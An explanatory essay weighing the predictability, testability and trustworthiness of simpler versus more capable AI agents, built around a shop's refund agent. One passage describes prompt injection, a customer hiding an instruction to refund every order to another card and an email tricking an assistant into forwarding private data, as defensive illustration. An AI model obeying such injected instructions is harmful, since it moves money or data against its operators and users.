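# Predictability, testability and trust as reasons to prefer less capable software agents in production

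## What a less capable agent is, and what predictable, testable and trusted mean

An AI agent is software that chooses and takes a series of actions to reach a goal, such as fixing a bug in a program or settling a customer's complaint. In most agents that companies now build, a large language model chooses the actions. A company that puts an agent into production, meaning live use in which its mistakes affect customers and records, can usually choose from several designs. One argument for choosing a less capable design is that people can more easily foresee what it will do, test it and rely on it. Engineers in older fields reason similarly. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that flight software and nuclear reactor protection systems must respond identically every time, even where a more variable system would do well on average.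 However, less capable agents also fail at jobs that more capable ones can finish.

### Agents, models, scaffolds and workflows

The word "agent" has no standard definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare two companies' definitions in *Defining AI Agents*. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", so its criterion is whether the system works without help. Anthropic's criterion is whether the language model directs its own process and use of tools. In *Building effective agents*, a blog note on Anthropic's December 2024 guide of the same name, Willison complains that most people who use the word assume everyone else shares their definition.

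A language model alone only turns text into more text. To act, it needs a scaffold, which is ordinary code that gives the model its instructions, stores its memory, offers it tools (functions such as "look up this order") and carries out the model's calls to them. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) stresses that a company deploys this whole system, including the people in it, and that one overly broad permission can undermine an otherwise capable model.

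When programmers write the order of steps into the scaffold, the system is a workflow, even if a model performs some of the steps. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* reserves "agent" for systems in which the model picks the next step, but reports that some customers call workflows agents too. The wider usage suits the question of what to deploy, since a company will normally be considering both kinds.

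### A refund agent in three designs

An online shop might want software to handle refund requests. A customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and she wants her money back.

In design A, a small classifier (a model trained only to sort text into a few categories) labels the message "damaged goods". Written rules then determine the outcome. If the order is under 30 days old and cost less than £50, the system pays. Otherwise, it refuses or passes the case to a clerk.

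In design B, code fetches the order and the shop's refund policy and gives them to a strong language model with the message. The model drafts a decision and a reason. Code then checks that the refund does not exceed what the customer paid, and pays it. The steps run in the same order for every customer.

In design C, the same strong model receives the message and a set of tools: order records, courier tracking, policy search, email and payments. It works in a loop until it determines that the case is closed. It may request a photograph, or find that the shop charged the customer twice and refund the second charge as well. Designs A and B would take such steps only if a programmer had planned for them.

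| | Design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Small classifier | Strong language model | Strong language model |
| What settles the decision | Written rules | The model's draft | The model |
| Who sets the order of steps | Programmers, in advance | Programmers, in advance | The model, case by case |
| What can move money | Code | Code, up to the price paid | The model, through a payment tool |

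B and C differ mainly in the freedom to choose steps, if the shop sets the same payment limit for both. The comparison between A and B is less clean, because B uses a stronger model and also leaves the decision to that model instead of to rules.

### Three ways to be less capable

The shop could make design C less capable in three ways. It could put a weaker model into the same loop, fix the order of steps (which gives design B), or keep the model and the loop but restrict the permissions, for instance by capping payments at £50. Each change narrows the range of tasks the system can finish, but only the weaker model makes it worse at reading a muddled letter.

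*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes similar distinctions. It separates an agent's capability from its autonomy, which is how far its designers let it run without its user's involvement, and from its agency, which depends on the tools it can use. An agent that has only a calculator can still have high autonomy if it works through sums without its user. One with a browser and many other tools has more agency, but less autonomy if it stops to ask its user for guidance.

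An agent's freedom has two parts. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) grades agents by how little the user contributes and by how little of the path the developers wrote in code. An agent can have a lot of one kind of freedom and little of the other. A clerk who approves every payment restrains design C without fixing its steps, while design B has fixed steps but can run all night without a clerk.

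An argument for one of these cuts may not support the others. Suppose a customer hides an instruction in her message telling the model to refund every order on the account to a different card, an attack known as prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a software-security organisation's list of risks, describes a similar attack on an assistant that should only summarise email but whose mail tool can also send it. A malicious incoming message tricks the model into forwarding private information. OWASP suggests installing a tool that can only read, signing in with read-only rights, or making the user press "send". None of these changes the model. Similarly, a payment cap limits the shop's loss however capable the model is, so wanting to limit damage is a reason for fewer permissions, not for a weaker model. In fact, OWASP lists a poorly performing model among the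 triggers of harmful actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that excessive agency moved from sixth place to third in the newer edition of the list.

The independence also holds in the other direction. A shop that wants its testers to cover every path has a reason to prefer design B to design C, but no reason to replace B's model with a smaller one. A £50 cap reduces the cost of design C's worst case, but C's next step is as hard to predict as before because it can still choose freely among its tools. Writers on governance sometimes confuse the senses. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), for example, suggests that agents which merely execute predefined workflows may need minimal oversight. That holds only if their permissions are small too, since a fixed workflow with unlimited access to the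 payment system can still overpay customers every night.

Companies do limit capability and permission separately. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme at ExxonMobil that rates what a system can do on one five-level scale and what it may do on another. One system finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It could run the whole repair unsupervised, but a person approves the consequential actions because a bad repair can corrupt data that other systems depend on. Another system helps engineers who must review about 20,000 field reports a year. It may only advise, because nobody can correct the size of equipment once it is down the well. The company set both systems' permissions one level below their capability, without using weaker models. These are the company's own descriptions, not measured comparisons, so they show that the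 separation is workable but not what it gained. The practice seems common, since most of the deployment teams interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) run one of the strongest available models inside a structured workflow.

### Deterministic, predictable, reliable

An agent is predictable to the extent that someone can tell in advance what it will do or whether it will succeed, so predictability depends on the person as well as the program. It differs from determinism, which means giving the same output whenever the input is the same. A long deterministic program can still surprise its author the first time it runs. A fair die is random, but anyone can state its odds and use them to plan around a thousand throws.

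Design A's classifier, for example, may always return the same label for the same message, but customers seldom send the same message twice. Rabanser and colleagues test agents with rewordings, such as "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan", because systems often treat them differently. A deterministic classifier can mislabel the second phrasing every time, and nobody will know until a customer uses it. Once the failure has appeared, though, determinism lets an engineer reproduce it and look for the cause.

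Design C, by contrast, may respond to the same message with different actions on different days, because language models normally generate text with some randomness and small differences in floating-point arithmetic can add more. The shop may still know the odds of each action well if it has run enough trials and next month's customers resemble last month's.

An agent's outcome can be predictable even when its behaviour is not. Design C might refund the cracked kettle on every trial but reach that decision by a different trajectory, or sequence of actions, each time. Rabanser and colleagues score outcome and behaviour separately because shifting sequences complicate audits and change how an agent can fail, though they grant that variety may do no harm in open-ended creative work. Design A's behaviour is predictable, and anyone can trace it to a line of code, but whether a given refund was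 right depends on whether the kettle was really cracked, which no rule in the program checks.

Reliability is different from predictability. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues use the definition from the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, which describes reliability as the probability of operating without failure for a specified period in a specified environment. Pan, Hong and Xie add that a claim of reliability means little until someone has defined what counts as a failure, stated the conditions of use and produced evidence for the exact configuration in service. An agent can meet these requirements without anyone being able to predict which cases it will get wrong. Imagine two refund agents that each get 95% of cases right. One fails on every order paid for with a gift card, and the other fails on scattered cases with no visible pattern. They are equally reliable over the same mix of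 orders, but the shop can send gift-card orders to a clerk and cannot do the same with the scattered failures.

Rabanser and colleagues treat predictability as one component of reliability and measure it narrowly, by whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success. Separating predictability from reliability is more useful here, because simpler agents could be more predictable without being more reliable, or the reverse.

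A reliability figure can also mislead when an agent is allowed to decline to act. Pan, Hong and Xie would count it as a success when a system recognises that it lacks grounds for a conclusion and hands the case to a person. That is sensible, but it means that design A could score very high on reliability by passing six requests in ten to the clerk. Rabanser and colleagues similarly observe that a less capable system can be highly reliable within its envelope, meaning the range of conditions it is meant for. A reliability figure should therefore be reported with the share of cases that the agent settles.

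### Testable

Testability is how much evidence a feasible amount of testing can give about future behaviour. Freedman's classic analysis, *Testability of Software Components* (1991), takes two ideas from hardware testing. A component is *observable* if its output depends only on its visible inputs, so that the same inputs always give the same output. It is *controllable* if testers can produce every output its specification allows by choosing a suitable input.

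Freedman uses small functions as examples. One multiplies its input by a number stored elsewhere in the program. Given 3, it returns 0 while the stored number is 0, and 6 after something changes that number to 2. A tester who does not know about the stored number sees the same input produce two different outputs and can conclude very little from either. The remedy is to make the stored number an explicit input. Another function's specification allows it to return any whole number from zero upwards, but the function computes the remainder after division by three, so a tester could search forever for an input that yields 7. The remedy is to narrow the specification to 0, 1 and 2. Freedman warns that, with such changes, the version engineers modify for testing may differ from the version they ship.

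The refund designs differ on both counts. Design A depends on the message, the order record, the date and the rules, all of which testers can set by hand, and it has three possible outputs: pay, refuse or pass on. Design B can keep the same three outputs if the code accepts nothing else from the model, and everything the model sees passes through one point where testers can record it. The model's random choice of words remains a hidden influence, so testers must repeat each case. In design C, the model's next action depends on every tool result so far, and those results depend on its earlier choices, so testers must judge the entire trajectory. They can regain control by substituting a simulated courier and a simulated customer, but Freedman's warning then applies in full.

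Freedman also explains why a few tests can sometimes stand for many. If testers can divide the inputs into classes whose members the program treats alike, one test from each class is enough. The hard part is finding the classes. They are easy to find in design A's rules, which separate orders under 30 days old from the rest and orders under £50 from the rest. Nobody has such a list for the ways people describe a broken kettle. This problem affects design C most, but it also affects A's classifier.

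### Trusted and trustworthy

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on an agent, and trustworthiness is whether the agent merits that reliance. Either can exist without the other. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Pan, Hong and Xie cite, a passenger relied on inaccurate information about bereavement fares from the airline's chatbot. Caution can also be misplaced. Lassiter and Bent summarise a user study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants hesitated to give an agent instructions because they could not tell how far it would go, while others misunderstood when they needed to take over.

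A survey or user study could settle whether people trust simpler agents more, but judging whether those agents *deserve* more trust requires records of their failures. A manager may trust design A because she can read its rules, and customers may trust design C because it writes a courteous letter, but the shop can't learn from either fact how often the money goes to the right person.

### Three positions

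Some people would prefer the simpler agent wherever it can do the job, because they can predict what it will do and test it. Others would deploy the more capable agent, because they think most failures come from a lack of ability and that a stronger system notices and fixes its own mistakes. Anthropic's guide *Building Effective AI Agents* also describes agents as able to recover from errors. A third group would let a capable model make the judgements but use ordinary code and restricted permissions to set fixed limits on what it can do.

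The positions overlap in practice. *Building effective agents* advises developers to find "the simplest solution possible" and recommends workflows where predictability matters. But it also lists customer support, including refunds, as a natural fit for agents.

Part of the disagreement is about facts. A weaker model may not behave more predictably than a strong one, since it may fail in more ways. Fixed steps rule out some errors but also prevent the system from adapting when a case does not fit, and only measurement can show which effect is larger. The third camp's position requires limits that hold under pressure and prevent enough damage to outweigh the lost ability. The rest of the disagreement is about how many additional correct refunds the shop would give up for failures it can predict, which depends on what the company values.

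## The case that simpler agents are easier to test and trust

Much of the case for simpler agents is arithmetic that anyone can check before running an experiment, starting with the number of different things a system might do.

### Counting paths

A path is one complete route through a program. A refund workflow might contain three yes-or-no checks: whether the order is under 30 days old, whether it cost less than £50, and whether the customer has claimed before. These give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths, so a tester can list them all and invent a customer for each. If a model instead chooses one of four tools at each of ten steps, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible tool sequences. With the five tools of design C, the refund agent that picks its own steps, there are almost ten million.

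These counts are crude. Most of the million sequences are absurd, such as ten searches of the same policy in a row, and a competent model will hardly ever produce them. But the counts also ignore the amount and card number in every payment call. The tester needs to know how many sequences the agent will follow in practice, and nobody can work that out by reading the code.

*AgentAssay* (2026), a paper on testing agents built on language models, estimates how many distinct paths an agent can take with a formula from ecology. Biologists use it to estimate how many species live in a forest from how many they have seen only once or twice. If test runs produce d distinct paths, of which f₁ appear once and f₂ appear twice, the estimated total is d + f₁²/(2f₂). Say 200 runs of the refund agent yield 60 distinct paths, 40 of them seen once and 10 seen twice. The estimate is 60 + 1,600/20 = 140, so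 the tests have covered about 43% of the paths. If programmers have laid out the routes as an explicit graph, a tester can instead list every path up to a chosen length and get a firm upper limit on their number.

Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, made a more careful count for an older kind of agent, which programmers build from beliefs, desires and intentions. Each agent has a library of plans, each with a condition for when it applies. An agent with the goal of getting home might have a plan to catch the train if one is due, a plan to cycle if the weather is dry and it has a bicycle, and a plan to take the bus, which always applies. If the trains are late, the agent drops that plan and tries another. Plans can contain further goals, which have plans of their own, so the program forms a tree of goals and plans.

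Winikoff and Cranefield count paths from the bottom of the tree upwards. Suppose every goal has two plans, and every plan above the lowest level has two sub-goals. A goal at the bottom can succeed in two ways, one for each plan. A plan one level up succeeds only if both its sub-goals do, so it can succeed in 2 × 2 = 4 ways. The goal above it has two such plans, so it can succeed in 8 ways. Another level gives 8 × 8 = 64 ways for a plan and 128 for the goal at the top. In general, if each goal has j plans and each plan has k sub-goals, the count for a goal is j times the kth power of the count for a goal one level down.

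So far the agent gives up when a plan fails. If it can try its other plan instead, each way the first plan can fail may be followed by each way the second can succeed. With two one-action plans, a and b, this doubles the number of successful paths from two to four: a works, b works, a fails and then b works, or b fails and then a works. The increase is larger in deeper trees, because the number of ways to fail multiplies at every level.

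| Levels of goals | Successful paths, no second attempts | Successful paths, second attempts allowed | Failed paths, second attempts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 1,024 | 1,922 |
| 3 | 128 | about 6.3 trillion | about 18 trillion |

The three-level tree contains only 62 actions. A tree with the same three levels but three plans per goal and three sub-goals per plan has about 10¹⁰⁷ successful paths. Nearly 10⁴⁸ remain even after excluding runs in which more than a tenth of the actions fail.

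Real programs don't form such regular trees, so Winikoff and Cranefield also counted the paths in a system that Daimler used to manage business processes. Its tree has 57 goals and 294,912 successful paths without second attempts. Second attempts raise that number to between 10¹² and 3 × 10²⁰, depending on how many actions each plan contains. The system's developers had already reported that testing effort grew noticeably with the size of the program, and that they struggled to find conditions under which all their test scenarios ran correctly.

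Winikoff and Cranefield concluded that testing a whole system of this kind is not feasible, but they required the tests to cover every path, which is often infeasible for ordinary software too. By their calculation, a conventional program of 62 statements can have almost seven billion paths, although a typical one has far fewer. In *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, Winikoff (2017) therefore tried a weaker standard, under which tests must take each branch at least once but not every combination of branches. The 62-action tree then needs 141 tests instead of more than 20 trillion. A conventional program of the same size, with a realistic number of error handlers, needs at most 122. In three of the four comparisons, the agents needed more tests than the conventional programs, but less than four times as many. In the fourth, the conventional program could need more. Switching off second attempts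 no longer saved much testing. Winikoff regards this standard as a bare minimum, since what an agent does next can depend on everything it has done before.

The weaker standard helps little with an agent run by a language model, because the code has very few branches to cover. Design C's scaffold is a loop that runs whichever of the five tools the model selects. A handful of test cases could exercise all of that code and reveal almost nothing about when the model will make a payment. That depends on the model's internal numbers, which don't give a tester a list of cases to check.

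Tests of workflows can also leave gaps, because covering every path does not cover every input. Winikoff and Cranefield point out that a one-line program that squares a number has a single path but endless possible inputs. Similarly, a tester can test every path through design B, where code fixes the steps and a model drafts the decision, and still know little about how the model assesses a photograph of a broken kettle.

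Path counting therefore supports the fairly narrow but useful claim that a tester can force a workflow down a rare route. Suppose one case in 1,000 goes to a branch for customers who paid twice. A random sample of 300 cases will miss that branch about 74% of the time. In a workflow, the tester can write an order with two payments and watch the branch run. The tester can give design C the same order but can't make the model follow a particular route.

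### What a clean test record proves

When testers can't run every path, they run a sample and draw conclusions from it. Suppose each run fails with the same probability p and no run affects another. The chance that n runs all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent that fails one time in twenty will still pass twenty tests in a row more than a third of the time.

A tester can find an upper limit on the failure rate p by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives the rate at which n runs would all succeed only 5% of the time. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 runs without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, meaning that a worse agent would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. A limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about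 30,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so showing a failure rate below 1% takes about 470 runs in all.

Somebody also has to judge each result. Butler and Finelli note in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that checking an answer can make a test take much longer than running the program. At five minutes a case, checking 30,000 refund decisions would take one clerk 2,500 hours, or well over a year of work.

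The rule of three does not take complexity into account, so 300 clean runs support the same 1% limit on the failure rate for design C as for design A, however many paths C has. The simpler agent's advantage is that engineers don't have to rely on sampling alone. Design A's limit on automatic payments is a line of code, and anyone who reads it and tries it at £49.99 and £50 knows what it does at every price. Only the classifier, the small model that sorts customers' messages, still needs a large sample.

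Evidence other than testing becomes more important as the required failure rate falls. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, wrote about software for aircraft and nuclear reactors, which has traditionally had to show a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours. Engineers testing one copy of a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours would expect to wait more than 1.1 million years for its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but these systems are so expensive that budgets rarely allow more than ten.

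Engineers fix the bugs they find, so a program improves during testing, but reaching the target this way can still take far too long. Butler and Finelli projected the improvement forward using data from six programs. In one of them, the probability of failure on each input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to below 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

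Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". Engineers who need to justify a higher level have to reason about how the system works, as well as watch it run. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* argues that this reasoning can be accurate only if engineers design the system for it, with few interacting components in any one reliability model and simple interactions between their failures. This is a much better argument for simplicity than the rule of three, because it means engineers can justify reliability claims for a simple design that no practical amount of testing could justify for a complicated one.

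The infeasibility result matters less for a refund desk. A shop that can tolerate one wrong refund in 1,000 needs about 3,000 test cases without an error, which is expensive but possible for any of the three designs. Butler and Finelli also found that slow systems are easier to test if the tests run much faster than the real work. A system that receives one input a day, and can be tested on each input in a tenth of a second, could in theory reach their 10⁻⁹ target in about 16 months. They warn that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, as does a language model working through a long case. The infeasibility result is therefore most worrying for agents that act very often or can do irreparable harm in a single action.

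All these figures are reliable only if the test cases resemble the agent's real work. If the shop ran its 300 cases in October, the results may not predict performance in January, when many complaints come from people returning gifts they didn't pay for. Fraudsters are a worse problem because they keep trying different messages until one works. Even if the agent fails only once in a million messages from honest customers, that low rate offers no protection once a fraudster has found a message that makes it fail.

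The test record also applies to only one version of the system. If the supplier replaces the model, the shop's 300 clean runs were of a system it no longer uses. The same is true if an engineer rewrites the model's instructions after a failure. The new instructions may well be better, but the shop has to start counting clean runs from zero again.

Runs can also depend on each other. Suppose the tester runs each of 30 customer messages ten times. If the agent nearly always treats the same message in the same way, the 300 runs provide little more evidence than 30 would, and the upper limit on the failure rate is closer to 10% than to 1%. Memory can also link runs, since a mistake the agent stores on Monday can spoil its decisions on Tuesday. Butler and Finelli add that if the failure rate changes during a mission, testers must estimate it separately for each point in time, which takes even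 more testing.

A simpler agent avoids some of these problems. If the shop owns design A's classifier and rules, no supplier can change them without the shop's knowledge, and the £50 limit works the same way in January as it did in October. But the classifier can misread a gift return as easily as a larger model can. Design B gains less because, like design C, it depends on a supplier's model.

### Errors that accumulate

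Most jobs take several steps, and one bad step often ruins the result. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, and errors are independent and never corrected, the whole job succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A twenty-step job succeeds about 36% of the time. For a ten-step job to succeed 95% of the time, each step must succeed about 99.5% of the time. Anthropic recommends testing autonomous agents extensively in a closed environment because of their higher costs and the potential for compounding errors.

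Reliabilities multiply in the same way whether a programmer or a model chose the steps, so a fixed workflow with ten model calls, each 95% reliable, also completes only about 60% of its jobs. This is a reason to use fewer uncertain steps. Fixing their order helps only if it reduces their number or makes each one easier. Design B reduces the number because the model makes a single judgement about the kettle, whereas in Design C it might make ten. The code in Design B that fetches an order or compares two prices very rarely gets it wrong.

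Adding steps can improve the result. In what Anthropic calls prompt chaining, each model call works on the output of the one before. The system takes longer, but each call has an easier task, and code can check the output between calls. Suppose one call gets a job right 80% of the time. Splitting the job into three easier calls would raise that to 86% if each call succeeded 95% of the time, but lower it to 73% if each succeeded 90% of the time.

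People who favour more capable agents object that this arithmetic ignores an agent's ability to recover from failed steps. For example, an agent that gets no result from the courier's tracking page can search by order number instead. Winikoff and Cranefield calculated how much such second attempts help their agents when each action has a 5% chance of failing and each goal has three plans.

| Actions in a run without failures | Chance that the goal fails, no second attempts | Chance that the goal fails, second attempts allowed |
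|---|---|---|
| 7 | 30% | 0.64% |
| 25 | 72% | 0.81% |
| 79 | 98% | 0.86% |

Second attempts almost cancel the effect of length on the chance of failure, but they are also why these agents are so hard to test. In the 25-action case, they cut the chance of failure from 72% to less than 1% and raise the number of successful paths from 1.6 million to about 10¹⁰⁷. Winikoff and Cranefield considered removing second attempts to make testing easier, as well as keeping the trees shallow and sparse. They were unenthusiastic about both, since people choose this kind of agent for its flexibility and its ability to recover.

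This is a serious problem for the argument from path counting, because some of the extra paths let the agent finish a job after an action fails. But the calculation also assumes that every failed action is detected, that failures are independent, and that the agent always has another plan until it has tried all three plans. These assumptions may not hold for an agent run by a language model. When Winikoff and Cranefield relaxed the last one, giving the agent a 5% chance of finding no applicable plan each time it looked for one, the failure rate in the 25-action case rose from 0.81% to 12.8%.

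The assumption that failures are obvious when they happen is probably the most doubtful one for refunds. Winikoff and Cranefield distinguish an agent that fails at its goal from one that behaves incorrectly, and their example is a traffic controller that achieves its goal by turning every light at a junction green. Its actions all succeed, so nothing prompts it to try again. Similarly, when a refund agent misreads the shop's policy, the payment goes through and no tool reports an error. Anthropic considers it crucial that agents get "ground truth" from their environment at each step, such as the results of tool calls or of running code. A coding agent can run automated tests on its work, but the refund agent has no test that would detect a payment to the wrong person.

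The benefit of repair therefore depends on how many errors the agent notices. Consider again the ten-step job with a 5% chance of error at each step. If the agent catches and corrects half of its errors, and never spoils a correct step, the job succeeds 78% of the time. If it corrects four in five, the job succeeds 90% of the time. A stronger model may well notice more of its mistakes, in which case compounding errors are a reason to prefer it. Repair also carries risks. A payment request can time out after the bank has processed it, and an agent that mistakes the timeout for a failure and retries will pay the customer twice.

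### The preference for simplicity in software engineering

Long before language models existed, engineers preferred designs they could test. In 1991, Freedman proposed fixing an untestable component by narrowing what its specification allowed, and the NASA researchers wanted few interacting parts for much the same reason. Agent developers then ran into the same problem. Winikoff and Cranefield quote Munroe and colleagues, who reported in 2006 that extensive testing of their agents was mandatory but difficult because the agents kept behaving in unexpected ways.

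Winikoff and Cranefield advise proceeding with caution. They compare agents to pilots and surgeons, whom society trains, examines and certifies without any guarantee of how they will act in every situation. Where a mistake could be disastrous, they recommend precautions in the surrounding system, such as a second check of the information or the equivalent of a co-pilot. The comparison slightly weakens the case for simpler agents, since people already rely on professionals whose behaviour nobody can test exhaustively. But a pilot's examiners know a good deal about how people fail, and everyone has had much less time to learn how language models fail.

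Anthropic applied the preference for simplicity to language models in its December 2024 guide, *Building effective agents*. It reported that the most successful of the dozens of teams it had worked with used simple patterns they could combine rather than complex frameworks. It advised that a single model call is enough for many applications if the developer supplies relevant documents and a few examples. It also warned that ready-made frameworks can hide the text that passes to and from the model and lead developers to add unnecessary complexity. It recommended agents only for open-ended problems in which nobody can predict the number of steps, and said that anyone who deploys one must have some trust in the model's decisions.

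The guide describes how a small restriction made a coding agent more reliable. Anthropic found that the model made mistakes with relative file paths, which give a file's location starting from the current folder, after the agent had moved to a different folder. The engineers changed the tool to accept only absolute paths, which give the full location, and the model then used it flawlessly. The change removed a source of error without weakening the model or fixing the order of its steps.

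Anthropic has revised the guide since 2024. The current text suggests sending easy questions to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and hard ones to the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5, both of which are newer than the original post. It still advises starting with the simplest solution. This advice comes from Anthropic's experience with its customers, so it is good evidence of what practitioners have found workable. But Anthropic gives no figures for how often the simpler designs did better, which makes the advice weak evidence of how much reliability practitioners gained.

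Anthropic advises adding complexity only when it "demonstrably" improves outcomes, which puts the burden of proof on the more complex design. Meeting that burden can take more test cases than a team has. Suppose a simpler design handles 90% of cases correctly and a more complex one would handle 93%. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the team would need about 1,350 cases for each design to show the improvement. A team with 300 test cases will probably see no clear difference and keep the simpler design, even if the more complex one is better.

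## The case that more capable agents are more dependable

People who favour more capable agents expect the work to change from month to month, whereas the arithmetic in favour of simpler agents assumes it will stay much the same. Customers describe a broken kettle in new ways, couriers redesign their tracking pages and suppliers rename the fields in their databases. People who expect such changes consider an agent dependable if it still gets the right result after them.

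### Enough responses for every disturbance

Cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, has a precise version of this idea. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) set out the law of requisite variety, under which a controller can hold an outcome steady only if it has enough different responses to the disturbances it meets.

The law follows from counting. Suppose 12 kinds of disturbance can reach the refund desk, the agent has three responses, and any one response leads to a different result for each kind of disturbance. Each response can then leave the right customer with the right amount of money for only one kind, so the agent can handle at most three of the 12 correctly. In general, d disturbances and r responses lead to at least d/r different results, however the agent chooses its responses. To get the same result every time, it needs at least as many responses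 as there are disturbances.

Design A, the classifier with written rules, has only three responses. Design C, the strong model that picks its own steps, has many more.

The counting assumes that each kind of trouble needs its own response, which is often false. A refund is right whether the kettle arrived cracked or never arrived. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* makes a similar criticism with the example of a bacterium, which finds food and avoids poisons with only two actions, moving randomly at a faster or slower rate. The shop should therefore count only the kinds of trouble that need different treatment, and a plain refund desk may have few of them.

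An agent also needs enough information to pick the right response. In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958), Ashby related his law to Claude Shannon's theorem on how much error a correction channel can remove from a message. If the shop gives design C twenty tools but no access to courier records, the model still can't tell a lost parcel from a false claim.

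The law requires different responses to different disturbances, not to the same one, so it isn't an argument for randomness either. An agent that always took the same correct steps for each kind of trouble would satisfy it and be completely repeatable. Design C's inconsistent handling of identical messages is a side effect of how language models work.

### When the data format changes

Rigid behaviour does the most harm when something the programmer relied on changes. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a flight database that, after an update, lists its fields in a new order and writes "Jan 15, 2025" instead of "2025-01-15". If the shop's order system changed in the same way, design A's code could no longer determine whether an order was under 30 days old. Depending on how the programmer handled errors, it would refuse every request or send every request to the clerk until somebody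 rewrote the code. Design C's model can read either format, and it can check the courier's delivery date if the order record looks odd, so the customer still gets her refund even though the steps vary.

Predictable behaviour and predictable outcomes can therefore conflict. Rabanser and colleagues concede that an agent that always repeats the same sequence of actions may be less able to adapt. Most models lost little accuracy when the researchers changed data formats. However, the tests covered only some of the changes that agents meet in practice and did not compare the models with fixed code.

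One advantage of Design A's failure is that staff will notice within hours if every refund stops. When an agent copes with most changes, the ones it handles badly can be harder to notice. If the new system writes "03/04/2026" instead, Design C may read that as 3 April in one case and 4 March in another, and pay or refuse accordingly without any error message.

Ji (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, describes how the company Manus helps its general-purpose agent recover from errors. A typical task takes about 50 tool calls, and some of them fail. Manus leaves each failed call and its error message in the text that the model reads before choosing its next action, whereas developers often delete the failed call and try again. Ji reports that keeping the error makes the model less likely to repeat the mistake. Manus also found that when the agent's records were too uniform, it repeated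 similar actions even where they no longer fitted, for example when reviewing 20 CVs. The engineers therefore added small random variations to the wording and layout of the records. Ji gives no figures for either technique.

### Hand-built structure goes out of date

Supporters of capable agents also argue that the fixed steps that make an agent reliable today will hold it back later. The argument derives from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay on the history of AI research. In chess, most researchers tried to write human understanding of the game into their programs, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton attributes this pattern to researchers designing their systems as if the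 amount of computation available were fixed, when it keeps getting cheaper. He grants that built-in knowledge "always helps in the short term", but says progress then levels off.

Sutton was writing about how researchers build AI, and a shop that needs refunds handled this year may care only about the short term. Rogers (2026) also separates a "hard" reading of the essay, in which scale is all you need, from a "soft" one, in which methods that rely on computation have historically outperformed those that rely on human knowledge. The soft reading is easier to defend, but it gives the shop no way to predict when its workflow will fall behind.

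*Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) offers the chess program Stockfish as a counterexample. Stockfish has been the top program since 2020, yet it combines a human-designed search method with a small neural network that evaluates positions. However, its engineers added the network because their hand-written rules for evaluating positions were limiting the program, as Sutton would have predicted.

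Martin (2025) applies Sutton's lesson to agents. In late 2024 he released a report-writing workflow in which one model call split the request into sections and others researched and wrote them in parallel. He avoided tool calling because models were then unreliable at it. Models improved within months, but his workflow couldn't benefit, and its reports were sometimes disjointed because no section's writer could see the other sections. He replaced it with agents that plan their own research, but each still wrote its own section. The reports remained disjointed until he moved all the writing to a final step. The new system scored 43.5 on DeepResearch Bench, a test of research agents, which put it in the top ten. Martin gives no score for the old workflow, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Onyx, a company with its own product to promote, claims first place on the same benchmark for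 a more structured design.

Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent's tools*, a blog post from December 2025, gives figures from before and after the removal. The company's agent answers staff questions by writing database queries. Vercel's engineers had built 17 tools for tasks such as searching the database's documentation, planning queries and checking them. They replaced these with two, one that runs any command in an isolated environment and one that runs the query. The model, Claude Opus 4.5, stayed the same.

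| Vercel's test on five questions | 17 tools | Two tools |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered successfully | 4 | 5 |
| Average time | 274.8 seconds | 77.4 seconds |
| Slowest case with the old tools | 724 seconds, failed | 141 seconds, succeeded |

Five questions are far too few to show that the new agent is more reliable, since an agent that succeeds 80% of the time would get all five right about a third of the time. Vercel's average of about 12 steps per question for the old agent is also puzzling, because one of the five questions took 100 steps, which alone would bring the average to 20. The gain in speed is more convincing. Vercel adds that the change worked only because its documentation was already clear and consistent.

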